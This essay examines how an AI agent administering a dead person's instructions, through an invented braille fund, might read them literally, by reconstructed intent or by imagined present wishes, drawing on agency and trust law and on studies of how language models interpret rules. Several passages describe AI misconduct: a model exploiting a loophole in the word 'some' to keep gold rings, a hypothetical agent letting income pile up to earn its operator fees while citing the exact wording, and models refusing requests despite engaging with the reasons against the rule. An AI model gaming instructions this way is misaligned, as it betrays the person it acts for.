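# How an AI agent should read a dead person's instructions in circumstances the person never foresaw

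## Instructions that outlast the person who gave them

A posthumous instruction is one that someone else carries out after the person who gave it has died. Wills and charitable trusts consist largely of such instructions. Until recently only people carried them out, but AI systems can now do much of the work, and one might continue for longer than any human executor lives. Sooner or later the world changes in a way the instruction's author never considered, and whoever acts on it has to decide what it requires, a problem much older than AI.

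The braille fund, an invented case, shows how much the answers can differ. Ruth dies in 2030 and leaves an AI agent $10 million, which yields $400,000 a year, with one instruction: "Use the income to teach the blind children of this town to read braille." By 2060, medical advances have left only two blind children in the town. Both use spoken text, and teaching them both braille would cost $20,000 a year.

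The agent could spend the $20,000 on a braille teacher and let the other $380,000 accumulate every year, since Ruth's sentence covers nothing else. Or it could consult letters she wrote around 2030 and find that she had known blind adults who never learned to read for themselves, and that she named her own town only because she knew the children there. It might conclude that she wanted blind children to be literate, in which case it would offer the two children their lessons and spend the rest on braille teaching in places where childhood blindness is still common. The agent could also ask what Ruth would tell it if she were alive today. She would find two blind children content with spoken text, and perhaps dozens of others in town who struggle to read because of dyslexia, and she might well tell it to hire reading teachers for them. Funding braille teaching elsewhere and hiring reading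 teachers in town both depend on what the agent believes about Ruth, and different letters would lead it to act differently.

Ruth is the *principal*, the person who gives the instructions, and the *agent* is the person or AI system that acts on her behalf. An *instruction* is anything the principal has communicated about what the agent should do, whether in a clause of a will, a spoken order or a line typed into a settings page. An agent that hires the braille teacher and banks the rest follows the *literal reading*, which means doing what the instruction says regardless of its purpose. An agent that works from the letters follows *reconstructed intent*, which is what the principal meant or aimed at when she gave the instruction, as far as the words and other evidence from that time reveal it. The *present-wish reading* means doing what the principal would want today if she were alive.

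Reconstructed intent and the present-wish reading involve different kinds of claim, though they are easy to confuse because both concern the person behind the words. Ruth had some aim in 2030, vague or clear, and the agent can be right or wrong about it as a historian can. The present-wish reading depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what she would want if she were alive in 2060. She did not live to 2060, so no fact about her life settles the answer.

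Lawyers and computer scientists mean different things by "agent". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of US common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an AI agent as software that perceives the world, reasons, and acts autonomously to carry out a user's instructions. This definition doesn't require consent or loyalty, and Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, holds that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Desai and Riedl still find the law useful as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet that engineers can pursue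 by their own means. It makes sense to use the law the same way here, since lawyers have spent centuries on agents whose principals were absent, unclear or dead.

### What death takes away

While the principal is alive, an agent in doubt can simply ask what they want. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The order doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, what other limits bind it, or whether and how often it must come back for consent. These questions are hard for whoever designs the agent, but the agent can put any of them to the user.

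Once Ruth dies, she can no longer answer the agent's questions, correct its work when it has misunderstood her, or revoke its authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a living principal can revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent so, even if she had agreed not to, with narrow exceptions such as powers she has given someone as security for a debt.

Ruth can leave notes. They might run to forty pages, on which primers to buy, how to choose a teacher and what to do if the teacher quits, but they would cover only the questions she had thought of. If the notes don't mention eye implants, the agent cannot tell whether Ruth considered them and decided that they made no difference, or never imagined them. If she were alive, the agent could ask her. Longer notes would leave fewer gaps, but the remaining gaps would be the ones she could not foresee, and those are the ones that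 matter thirty years later.

Death also undermines an argument about which of a person's conflicting instructions an agent should follow. Researchers in AI safety call an agent *corrigible* if it allows for its own flaws and preserves its principal's ability to correct them. Suppose Ruth, while still alive, tells the agent in March 2029 to buy braille books and in June to buy audio recordings instead. Almost everyone would expect a corrigible agent to buy the recordings, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why it should.

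Ruth's June instruction should override her March one because she needs to be able to correct the agent to stay in charge. If the agent clung to the March instruction, she could not correct it. If it gave every instruction equal weight and counted them up, she would have to repeat each correction until it outnumbered the original. So the later instruction must prevail, at least eventually. This is a better explanation than saying that the present has special authority. Every instruction takes time to arrive and to carry out, so an agent that obeyed only the Ruth of this instant would never act. It is also better than saying that Ruth knows more in June. Often she does, but people also forget things, and the same reasoning would let the agent refuse today's order because next year's Ruth will be wiser still.

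Once Ruth is dead, she cannot correct the agent, so much of the argument no longer applies. It does not support the present-wish reading, even though both put the present ahead of the past. While Ruth was alive, she could tell the agent that it had misjudged her. After her death, the agent has to imagine the Ruth of 2060 from its own beliefs about her, so her imagined answers repeat any mistakes in those beliefs and can never surprise the agent as a real correction would. The argument does not support the literal reading either. An agent defies a living principal if it holds permanently to what she wanted on one fixed date. After her death, doing this no longer blocks any attempt at correction, which removes an objection to the literal reading but gives no reason to adopt it.

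After Ruth's death, her later instructions still override her earlier ones, so a revision from 2029 takes precedence over a will from 2025, because she made the correction herself while alive. An agent that might be mistaken also still has reason to let somebody stop it. Ruth could give a niece or a committee that power in advance, or leave it to a court. But a niece who overrules the agent substitutes her own judgment for Ruth's, and that judgment may favor her own interests.

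### Who may act for the dead

According to the American Law Institute, the death of an individual principal ends an agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it. The notice requirement protects people who act without knowing of the death. In Arizona, for instance, under the Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, a person who acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney (one that lasts through the principal's incapacity) without actual knowledge of the principal's death still binds her successors. Some powers given as security also survive their creator's death. Otherwise the authority ends, because an agent acts under the principal's control and, legally, on a reasonable belief about what she wishes at the time of acting, and a dead principal can no longer exercise control or have wishes.

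People who want their instructions to last use other devices. A will takes effect at death, and an executor collects the property, pays the debts and hands over what is left. A trust can last for decades. Its creator, the *settlor*, transfers property to a trustee, who then owns it but must manage it for the people or purposes the settlor named. The trustee therefore needs no continuing authority from the settlor, so the trust survives her. She still has influence through her written terms and her choice of trustee, though courts sometimes let a trustee depart from those terms. Ruth's braille fund is in substance a charitable trust. With both devices, a living person, or a company run by living people, takes the dead person's place, reads the terms and is accountable for the result.

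As far as published accounts show, no legal system yet lets an AI system serve as executor in its own name, although nobody appears to have surveyed every country. The law firm Hull & Hull, in *Robo-Executor* (2026), says that Ontario does not allow it. "Person" in the province's statutes covers human beings and corporations but not software, and an AI system cannot swear an affidavit, assume liability or be examined under oath, all of which an estate trustee (Ontario's term for an executor) may have to do. The firm adds that software lacks the empathy and ethical reasoning the job demands, but this objection concerns ability rather than law and is likely to become outdated sooner than the others.

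The American position is much the same. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, reports that most states admit only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, as trustees. Murphy, a trusts lawyer, explores the idea of a "settlor-trained" AI, a model that learns from a person's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical cases, and then decides as that person would have. He finds the idea fascinating but leaves open whether anyone should act on it, partly because it could let the dead control their beneficiaries' lives forever. He and a colleague suggest a way round the rule on who may be a trustee. A limited liability company would serve as trustee, and its operating agreement would oblige its human manager to follow the AI system's directions. In milder versions, the AI system advises a human trustee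 or shares decisions with one. Ruth's arrangement would need something of this kind today. It would also put a person between the agent and the money, which Murphy counts as a safeguard against the system's errors. Its value as a safeguard must depend on when the manager may refuse a direction, because a manager who has to follow every direction cannot stop a mistaken one.

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), four states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have banned legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho was first, and Liebman recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that the bill's sponsor was worried about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. The bans change little for now, since AI systems had no such status to lose, but they stop judges from granting it later. A Missouri bill, *SB 1474*, would go further and bar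 AI systems from managing any legal entity and from holding title to property, and holding title is most of what makes someone a trustee.

The nearest legal route to an AI-run trustee is a draft law in Delaware. It would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all within a state-supervised test scheme (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). As of November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). Even if it passes, the company's power to own property would not automatically allow it to serve as trustee.

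Life.ru's *Завещание XXI века* (2026), relying on the newspaper Khaleej Times and the law firm Expatriate Law, describes a mother in Abu Dhabi who has already written many pages about her convictions and her hopes for her son. If she dies, his guardians are to consult ChatGPT on his schooling, religious upbringing, moves of home, contact with her relatives and non-urgent medical treatment. The chatbot only advises, and the guardians remain responsible. No court has approved the document, so its legal force is doubtful. Unlike Ruth, the mother provided for changed circumstances by requiring the adults to check every year, until the boy comes of age, whether her recommendations still serve his interests.

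### New facts, new categories and changed values

A yearly check helps only if the people or systems doing it know what kind of change to look for. Circumstances can change in several ways that the person who gave an instruction did not foresee, and a way of reading the instruction that works for one kind of change may fail for another.

The most obvious problem with the braille fund is that the facts have changed. Ruth assumed the town would have enough blind children to use $400,000 a year, but by 2060 it has two. The meaning of her words hasn't changed, so an agent that reads them literally knows exactly what to do, but doing it achieves very little good and leaves 95 per cent of the income idle. Reconstructing her intent works best in this kind of case. If the agent has good evidence of what Ruth wanted in 2030, it can keep that aim and work out what serves it under the new facts, much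 as a builder adapts a client's plans after finding unexpected rock under the site.

Now suppose a third child moves to town. Her eyes do not work, but an implant sends a camera's signal to her brain, and with it she can make out faces and large print. More facts will not settle whether she is blind, because the agent may already know everything about her eyes, the implant and what she can see. In 2030 "blind" covered people whose eyes did not work and people who could not see, and hardly anyone needed to say which they meant. The literal reading settled the cases of the two other children, but it does not settle hers. Reconstructed intent may still settle it if the letters show that Ruth cared about children who could not read print. The agent can then ask whether this child reads print well enough, instead of whether she counts as blind. But if Ruth simply pictured blind children as she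 had known them, nothing in her mind in 2030 decides the case, and an agent that announces what she "meant" is making it up. Under the present-wish reading, the agent can at least ask what Ruth would decide if she learned about implants, though it may not be able to predict her answer.

Values change too. Suppose Ruth's letters show she firmly believed that blind children should learn braille for their own good, whether they liked it or not. By 2060 most people in town think they owe a disabled child support in reading the way she prefers, and that pressing a method on her wrongs her. The two blind children prefer spoken text. Nobody disputes the facts or who counts as blind. Here the better the agent reconstructs Ruth's intent, the more faithfully it carries out a view that her neighbours' grandchildren find objectionable. Her letters helped the agent when the facts changed, but following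 them now commits it to her old opinion. The present-wish reading allows that Ruth might have changed her mind along with the town. Over thirty years many people do and many don't, so an agent that assumes she would have may only be attributing the town's opinion to her.

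## Following the words as written

An agent that reads Ruth's instruction literally does whatever her words cover in their ordinary sense, even if doing so no longer serves any purpose. It does nothing else, however much good that would do. It also ignores what Ruth privately had in mind. If her family had always used "blind" for anyone with thick glasses, the agent would still go by the word's ordinary meaning.

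But usage changes, and Ruth wrote thirty years before the agent's decision. Reading literally, the agent can therefore take her words as people understood them in 2030, which constitutional lawyers call original public meaning, or as people understand them in 2060.

### The meaning then or the meaning now

Schauer (2022), in *Unoriginal Textualism*, argues for reading the text of an old constitution in its present meaning, whereas lawyers who insist on the text usually want the older meaning. He points out that American courts often read ordinary statutes in their present meaning, with little controversy. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court used dictionaries from 1989 and 2009 to confirm the ordinary meaning of a word that Congress had enacted in 1947. The practice is not uniform, and in 1980 the Court used a dictionary from 1934. Schauer tentatively suggests that present meaning may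 better serve two purposes of a constitution, guiding people and constraining those in power.

Schauer admits that some phrases have changed too much in meaning to be read in their modern sense. The US Constitution promises the states a "Republican Form of Government" and protection against "domestic Violence", and nobody thinks the first entrenches the Republican Party or the second concerns abuse in the home. He treats such phrases as exceptions in a document that people can mostly read without historical research.

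The point about guidance applies only partly to the braille fund. Parents who want to know whether their child qualifies will read "blind" as people use it in 2060, and so will a niece who checks the agent's accounts. But the main reader is the agent, which can search the newspapers and dictionaries of 2030 in minutes, so it has little need for a meaning that requires no research. It is also acting for Ruth, who could only choose words from the language of her time.

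The 2030 meaning of "blind" leaves open whether the child with the implant qualifies, but present meaning may settle it. By 2060, people may have met thousands of implant users and settled on calling them sighted, in which case present meaning would exclude her. The agent could check current usage by asking people in the town, but it could not poll the speakers of 2030. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that a poll of 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions.

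Suppose that by 2060 most people wear lenses that display information, and call anyone without them "blind". Under the 2060 meaning, half the children in town would qualify for braille lessons. This is the "domestic Violence" problem again, and Schauer would presumably make an exception. But the agent has to find out what "blind" meant in 2030 to notice that an exception is needed, and once it knows that, it has little reason to prefer the newer meaning. A literal agent would do best to use the 2030 meaning wherever that gives an answer, and present usage only where it doesn't.

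An AI agent might not notice which meaning it is using, because it learns ordinary usage from its training text. A model from 2030 would tend to read Ruth's words as she did. A model that replaced it in 2055 might read them differently, without anyone having decided to change the reading.

### The case for literalism

The argument for reading Ruth's instructions literally has three premises. First, we can be certain only that she chose her words, and must infer everything else about her wishes. Second, an agent that keeps to her words has less room to substitute its own wishes for hers. Third, people who know that an agent will read their instructions literally can draft them accordingly. If all three are true, literalism gives the dead more control over what others do in their name than any alternative.

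Ruth chose her words, and the agent can verify that, but she didn't choose everything the agent must do to carry them out. Francis Lieber, a German-born scholar who taught in South Carolina, showed why in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839). In his example, a housekeeper gives a servant some money and tells him to fetch soup meat. Lieber lists eight things the servant must understand without being told. Among them are that the money is for the meat and isn't a present, that he should buy the kind of meat the household normally uses for soup, pay a fair price at a reasonably close butcher's and bring back the change, and that the meat is for the family and not for him. If she spelled out all eight, each one would need explaining in turn (what is a fair price, and how far is too far?), and she would never finish.

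Ruth's sentence has the same gaps. Using "the income" to teach the children could mean using as much of it as the teaching needs, or all of it. One literal agent hires a teacher for $20,000 and banks the remaining $380,000. Another spends $200,000 a year on each child's braille. Most people would think the second agent absurd, but only because they have some idea of what donors generally want, so they are already inferring aims she did not state.

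A defender of literalism can make the more modest claim that words set limits, and that claim is right. Lieber's servant has to fill gaps, but he may not come home with fish, and Ruth's agent may not spend the money on piano lessons. An agent that ignores such limits is no longer following an instruction, but Ruth's agent can't work out from them what to do with the $380,000.

The premise about substituted wishes has some support from an experiment on 61 US federal judges, which Posner and Saran (2026) repeated on GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*. Two other researchers ran the original. In the case they used, a woman has been badly hurt in a car accident, and a court has assessed her pain and suffering at $750,000. The judge must decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which has no cap. Some judges had a rule, to apply the law of the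 state where the accident happened. Others had a looser standard, to apply the law of the state with the closest ties to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. The judges followed the law, so defined, only 52 per cent of the time. They applied the cap less often than the law called for, by 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. The premise predicts this difference, since the looser wording left the judges more room for their own sense of justice. The evidence is thin, because the sample was small and the rule and the standard differed in content as well as in looseness.

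GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. In an earlier experiment with a war crimes appeal, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found that GPT-4o applied precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done and unlike professional judges. So these models can follow the law even when it goes against a sympathetic party. Posner and Saran leave open whether this makes the models better judges, since a judge who departs from the letter of the law may be using discretion that the law allows, or correcting an injustice.

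But neither experiment gave the model anything to gain. An agent with an interest in the outcome can exploit the wording of an instruction as easily as a theory of its purpose. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes a test in which a model has the goal of keeping as many gold rings as it can, and a user asks it for some of them. If the model takes "some" to mean one, it can comply and keep the rest. Suppose the company that runs Ruth's agent earns a fee on the money it manages. An agent that favours the company can let $380,000 accumulate every year and cite her exact words to justify it. Literalism restrains an agent that would openly overrule Ruth, but it does much less to restrain one that looks for a convenient reading of her words.

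Ruth could have added a clause sending the money to other towns if fewer than ten blind children lived in hers. Lawyers often write such clauses, but a clause, like any notes she left, would cover only what she foresaw.

People also don't normally write for literal readers, because they don't read literally themselves. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people to rate whether someone had broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb the customers. A blind man brings in a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the words of the rule but not its purpose, and another customer brings a badly behaved monkey, which breaks the purpose but not the words. Both words and purpose affected the ratings. In earlier data that Nunes and colleagues reuse, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering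 relied more on the words than people who had to answer within four seconds. If Ruth wrote as people usually do, she expected her reader to give some weight to her purpose. An agent that gives it none would hold her to a convention she never agreed to. The drafting argument therefore works only for principals who know, before they write, that the agent will read them literally.

### Whether readers agree on what the words require

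Literalism also needs the words to mean much the same to different readers. Otherwise Ruth's control depends on which agent she happened to hire. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI models agree. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023 listed principles for choosing between possible replies, and the researchers reworded 56 of them as direct requirements. Five open-weight models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then judged whether an AI system's replies in real user conversations complied with each requirement, answering yes or no.

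On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The rate was highest, at 94 per cent, for a rule that a reply must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. This is probably partly because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A judge reading a reply about cooking has to decide, without guidance from the rule's wording, whether silence on equality breaks the rule.

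He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, a quantity from information theory that is zero when all judges agree and rises as they divide more evenly. If a share p of the judges answers yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 0 when five judges split 5–0, 0.72 when they split 4–1, and 0.97 when they split 3–2, the most even split possible. A single dissenter therefore raises H to about three-quarters of its maximum.

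They then tried to reduce the disagreement by telling all five models how to read the rules. They wrote twelve strategies modelled on the canons that American lawyers use to interpret statutes. Under "Narrow", the judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words and does not guess at any purpose. Under "Broad", it does what best serves the purpose. Others are more specific, such as assuming that every word has an effect, or treating a list as complete. The table shows average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five rules on which the models had disagreed most. The last column is the plain average of the other five columns.

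| Strategy given to the judges | Few assumptions about the user | Equality | Caution | Only humanity's benefit | Human control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Narrow | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Make parts compatible | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Treat lists as complete | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
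| Give every word work to do | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Almost any shared strategy helped the models agree, though no strategy was best for every rule. Telling them to stick to the words (Narrow) made them agree about as much as telling them to pursue the purpose (Broad), so these figures don't show that literal reading leaves the reader less discretion. Agreement also doesn't mean the models are right, since all five can share a mistake.

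He and colleagues also tested how the models interpret rules when given no strategy. In cases where Narrow and Broad led to opposite answers, they checked which one each model's answer matched. All five models leaned towards Broad on average, although most leaned towards Narrow on a few rules, such as one against toxicity, racism and sexism. A principal who wants an agent to read instructions literally should therefore say so.

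Another of their experiments is relevant to drafting instructions for a literal reader. They had a model rewrite rules until a judge reached the same verdict under all twelve strategies. Sometimes a small change was enough. When a duty to "respect" everyone's privacy, property and so on became a duty not to infringe them, average entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. But one procedure, which repeatedly chose the rewording that left the least disagreement, turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The new rule is easier to apply because anyone can tell whether a reply contains a song. Ruth could make her instruction just as easy to apply by asking for 200 hours of braille lessons a year, but it would then be even less useful when the children stopped needing them.

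### Models as judges of ordinary meaning

If Ruth does want a literal agent, it has to interpret words by their ordinary meaning, and some American judges have already consulted chatbots about what that meaning is. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models are trained on so much everyday text that their answers should reflect how people use words.

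Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this on 15 models with 138 insurance disputes, for which they already had answers from more than 1,300 people. They asked each model about each dispute in nine wordings, for instance swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to every dispute under the plainest wording. Some of the wordings contain double negatives that would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases.

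GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With the most favourable wording and cut-off, it matched the majority 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". In one case where it differed from the majority, an artist filled her bathtub with paint, which leaked through the floor. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured paying her claim, but only 17 per cent of people favoured paying it.

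An 83 per cent match may be better than it sounds. Purushothama and colleagues report that Martínez found a similar rate for GPT-4 on questions from decided US cases, and concluded that models can track the consensus of laypeople at least as well as the court can. They reply that a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably show when it is wrong.

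Most of these models were small or old even in 2025. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave fairly steady answers across wordings, but they still matched people's answers poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) also reports that leading models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and agree with people to some degree, though they still occasionally give implausible answers. The instability looks temporary, but the mismatch with human readers may last longer. The mismatch can also be harder to notice when a model is steady, because someone who rephrases the question and gets the same answer will tend to trust it.

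A single confident answer can also hide the fact that a word has more than one reasonable reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model asked about a contested word may present one view of what the word should cover as a fact about usage, and leave out the rival readings. If Ruth's agent asks itself whether the girl with the implant is blind and answers only "no", the niece who reviews its decisions may never learn that "yes" was just as defensible. If the agent recorded both readings and its reason for choosing between them, she could at least challenge the choice.

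### What newer models do when words and purpose conflict

None of those tests sets the words of a rule directly against its purpose. Nunes and colleagues did this with the restaurant story and others like it, first on older models and then on four newer ones: Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Like people, all four gave weight to both. The words counted for about twice as much as the purpose, and this held when the prompt was changed or the rating scale reversed. The models' average ratings also correlated closely with people's, typically at about 0.9. Most models didn't change when given longer to reason, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat more weight to purpose.

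The models He and colleagues studied leaned towards broad readings instead. The most likely explanation is that the rules were of different kinds. "No dogs" is a short, concrete ban with clear limits, while a duty to show a desire only for humanity's benefit has hardly any literal content to apply. Ruth's sentence is closer to the ban on dogs, so current models would probably give her words more weight than her purpose, but still give her purpose some weight.

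A model may recognise that a rule has lost its point and still follow it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help in getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. They refused 75.4 per cent of the time, even though in most cases they engaged with the reason that undermined the rule. Safety training may explain much of this, since a user who wants to evade somebody else's rule looks like a risk, whereas Ruth's agent would be interpreting its own instructions. Still, an agent might plausibly report every year that the two children don't want braille lessons and book the teacher anyway.

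The restaurant story is easier than Ruth's case in one important way, because Nunes and colleagues told their readers why the restaurant had banned dogs. Ruth's sentence gives no reason for teaching braille, so an agent willing to weigh her purpose would first have to find out what it was.

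## Reconstructing what the person meant

"What Ruth meant" can refer to three things, and an agent needs to know which one it is looking for. Canale and Tuzet's *Legislative Intentions and Counterfactuals* takes this distinction from the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, who drew it for statutes, but it applies equally well to one person's instructions.

Ruth used "the income" to mean whatever the $10 million earns, and "this town" to mean the one she lived in. She also had expectations about the cases her words would cover. She may have pictured about forty children, enough to use up the income at $10,000 each, in a classroom she had once visited. Her purpose was whatever she hoped the lessons would achieve. By 2060 her expectations have turned out wrong, but that need not change what she meant by her words or what her purpose was.

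Often the person's expectations were never part of the instruction. Fallon (2015), in *The Meaning of Legal "Meaning"*, gives the example of a parent who tells a child never to be cruel. If the parent used to take the child fishing and the child later learns that fish suffer, she follows the instruction by giving up fishing. The parent most likely meant her to avoid what really is cruel, not just what the parent then believed to be cruel.

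Sometimes, though, a person gives an instruction only because they expect a particular result. Fallon also imagines a landowner in the segregated American South who opens a park with a sign reading "People of good character only" and expects, like most white people there, that this will keep out everyone who is black. A black man of impeccable character points out that he qualifies. Fallon leaves open what the sign means, but an agent that reconstructs the owner's intent has to admit that the owner meant to keep him out. The agent may still have an excellent moral reason to let him in, but that reason doesn't come from what the owner wanted.

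A real dispute fell between these two examples. Several American states drew jurors from the list of people entitled to vote, under laws passed before women could vote. When women gained the vote, courts had to decide whether they could also serve on juries. Pennsylvania's court said yes in 1921, while those of Illinois and Massachusetts said no. In *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution*, Richard Posner (1986) says Pennsylvania had the better argument, though he calls it no more than plausible. (He was a federal judge and is the father of the Posner who tested GPT-5 on legal cases.) The legislators certainly expected male jurors, but they could easily have written "men", and they probably just assumed that anyone fit to vote was fit to serve. Posner calls this a problem of "intention about intention", meaning whether the legislators intended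 their expectations to bind people in a future they had not imagined. Ruth's agent can ask the same question about the forty children in the classroom.

### Excluding what she never thought of

An example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggests that people mean more by an instruction than its words and some general purpose, even if their expectations don't define it. Someone says, "Shew the children a game." The other person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice, and ruled them out, when he gave the order, and plainly he need not have.

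When he protests, he is still reporting what he meant, not giving a new order. He already cared about what the children learned, and gambling conflicts with that. If anyone had mentioned dice beforehand, he would have said no without changing his mind about anything. An intention can therefore exclude things the person never thought of. If it couldn't, every instruction would have to be spelled out endlessly, like Lieber's order for soup meat.

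Suppose the best-qualified braille teacher in Ruth's town slaps children's hands when they make mistakes. Ruth's instruction covers this teacher's lessons, but Ruth never considered such a teacher. An agent that hires someone else isn't overruling Ruth if she would have been appalled by the slapping.

That condition matters because there is another explanation of why unforeseen cases fall outside an instruction. In another of Fallon's examples, the owner of a private park tells the gatekeeper, "No vehicles are allowed in the park." A visitor has a heart attack and dies after the gatekeeper turns the ambulance away. The owner could complain that no reasonable person would have understood the order that way. Fallon treats this *reasonable meaning* as separate from what the owner intended, since neither the owner nor the gatekeeper had thought about ambulances beforehand, and he says that moral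 judgment helps to determine it. The two explanations usually give the same result, but they could differ if the owner really didn't care whether visitors died. The ambulance would still be allowed in under the order's reasonable meaning, but might not be under an accurate reconstruction of that owner's mind. In the same way, if Ruth's letters praise teachers who slap, the agent should still refuse to hire one, but it should not claim to be refusing on her behalf.

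The dice and ambulance examples call for reading an instruction more narrowly than its words. Ruth's agent mostly needs to read hers more broadly, because her words don't cover spending the remaining $380,000 outside the town or on anything but braille. A broader reading is harder to justify. If the children already know every game in the house and ask for a story, the speaker might be delighted to find them listening to one, but it would be odd to say he had ordered it. To spend the money on something Ruth's words don't cover, the agent needs evidence of her purpose and some reason to think she would have let it pursue that purpose by other means.

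### Asking the absent lawgiver

Aristotle described the most influential way of handling unforeseen cases in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He argued that laws have to be stated in general terms, so some cases will not fit them. In such a case, a judge should correct the omission by saying what the lawgiver would have said if he had been present, and would have put into the law if he had known. Aristotle called this correction *equity*.

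Reconstruction resembles the present-wish reading because both put a question to someone who cannot answer, but they differ in what the judge may change about that person. Aristotle's judge imagines giving the lawgiver new facts but leaves his aims as they were. Ruth's agent would likewise imagine telling the Ruth of 2030 about the two children and the spoken text, then asking what she meant her instruction to achieve in such a case. The present-wish reading also lets her aims change. Philosophers dispute whether either kind of imagined answer can be true.

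Posner revived the method for modern judges under the name *imaginative reconstruction*. He compares a judge to a platoon leader whose attack runs into an unexpected enemy pillbox. The platoon leader can charge it or go round it, and he radios his company commander for orders. The commander answers "Go", but the rest of the message is garbled, and the radio then fails. Doing nothing for lack of an intelligible order would be irresponsible, because the platoon leader knows from "Go" that the commander wanted him past the pillbox and would rather he chose a route than let the attack fail. Posner thinks judges with an unclear statute should likewise ask what the legislators who wrote it would have wanted them to do when communication had broken down.

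Posner considers the objection that a platoon leader who has to guess will simply do what he thinks best. Posner replies that a lieutenant works within the army's doctrine and has no authority to replace it with his own. The creativity in this kind of interpretation lies in imagining how somebody else would have acted, "knowing what you know as well as what he knows".

In some respects the comparison suits Ruth's agent better than it suits a judge. A legislature has hundreds of members who vote for the same bill for different reasons, and many scholars doubt that it has an intention at all, whereas Ruth was one person. Posner also worries that a statute may have no purpose beyond a bargain between interest groups, which is less likely to be true of Ruth's gift.

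The comparison fits badly in other respects. Ruth's message arrived complete, but circumstances have changed since she wrote it, so the agent cannot be sure that anything is missing. The platoon leader also has training manuals and knows the plan of attack, while the agent has only one sentence and some letters from Ruth. He will lose the battle if he waits, whereas unspent income can still do good next year, so the agent can more easily justify a short delay to look for more evidence. Delaying for decades, though, would amount to ignoring her instruction.

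Frank Easterbrook, another federal judge, took the opposite view of unclear statutes. He proposed that courts apply a statute to a matter only if it expressly addresses the matter or hands it over to judges to develop. Under that rule, Ruth's agent would teach the two children and have no authority to do more. Posner answers that people are bad at making rules for the future, so Easterbrook's rule would make much legislation obsolete within a few years. But he admits that his own approach assumes the interpreter is a subordinate whose job is to help the author's project succeed, and that no text can supply this premise. Ruth's agent can accept it more easily than a judge can, since acting for her is the only reason the agent has the money.

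### The heir who killed his grandfather

In 1882 a sixteen-year-old named Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather Francis. According to *The Letter Of The Law*, Francis had left Elmer almost all of his estate, and Elmer feared that Francis would change the will. Elmer went to prison, and in 1889 the New York Court of Appeals had to decide, in *Riggs v. Palmer*, whether he could still inherit. The state's statute on wills did not mention murderers. Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority, conceded that the statute, read literally, gave Elmer the property.

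He still ruled against Elmer. He wrote that the legislators had intended people to receive what a will left them, but could never have intended this for someone who had killed to get it, and would have provided for such a case if they had thought of it. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* recounts that he drew on Aristotle and quoted an old test for unforeseen cases, which is to "suppose the law-maker present" and ask him whether he meant to include the case. He also invoked the common-law maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

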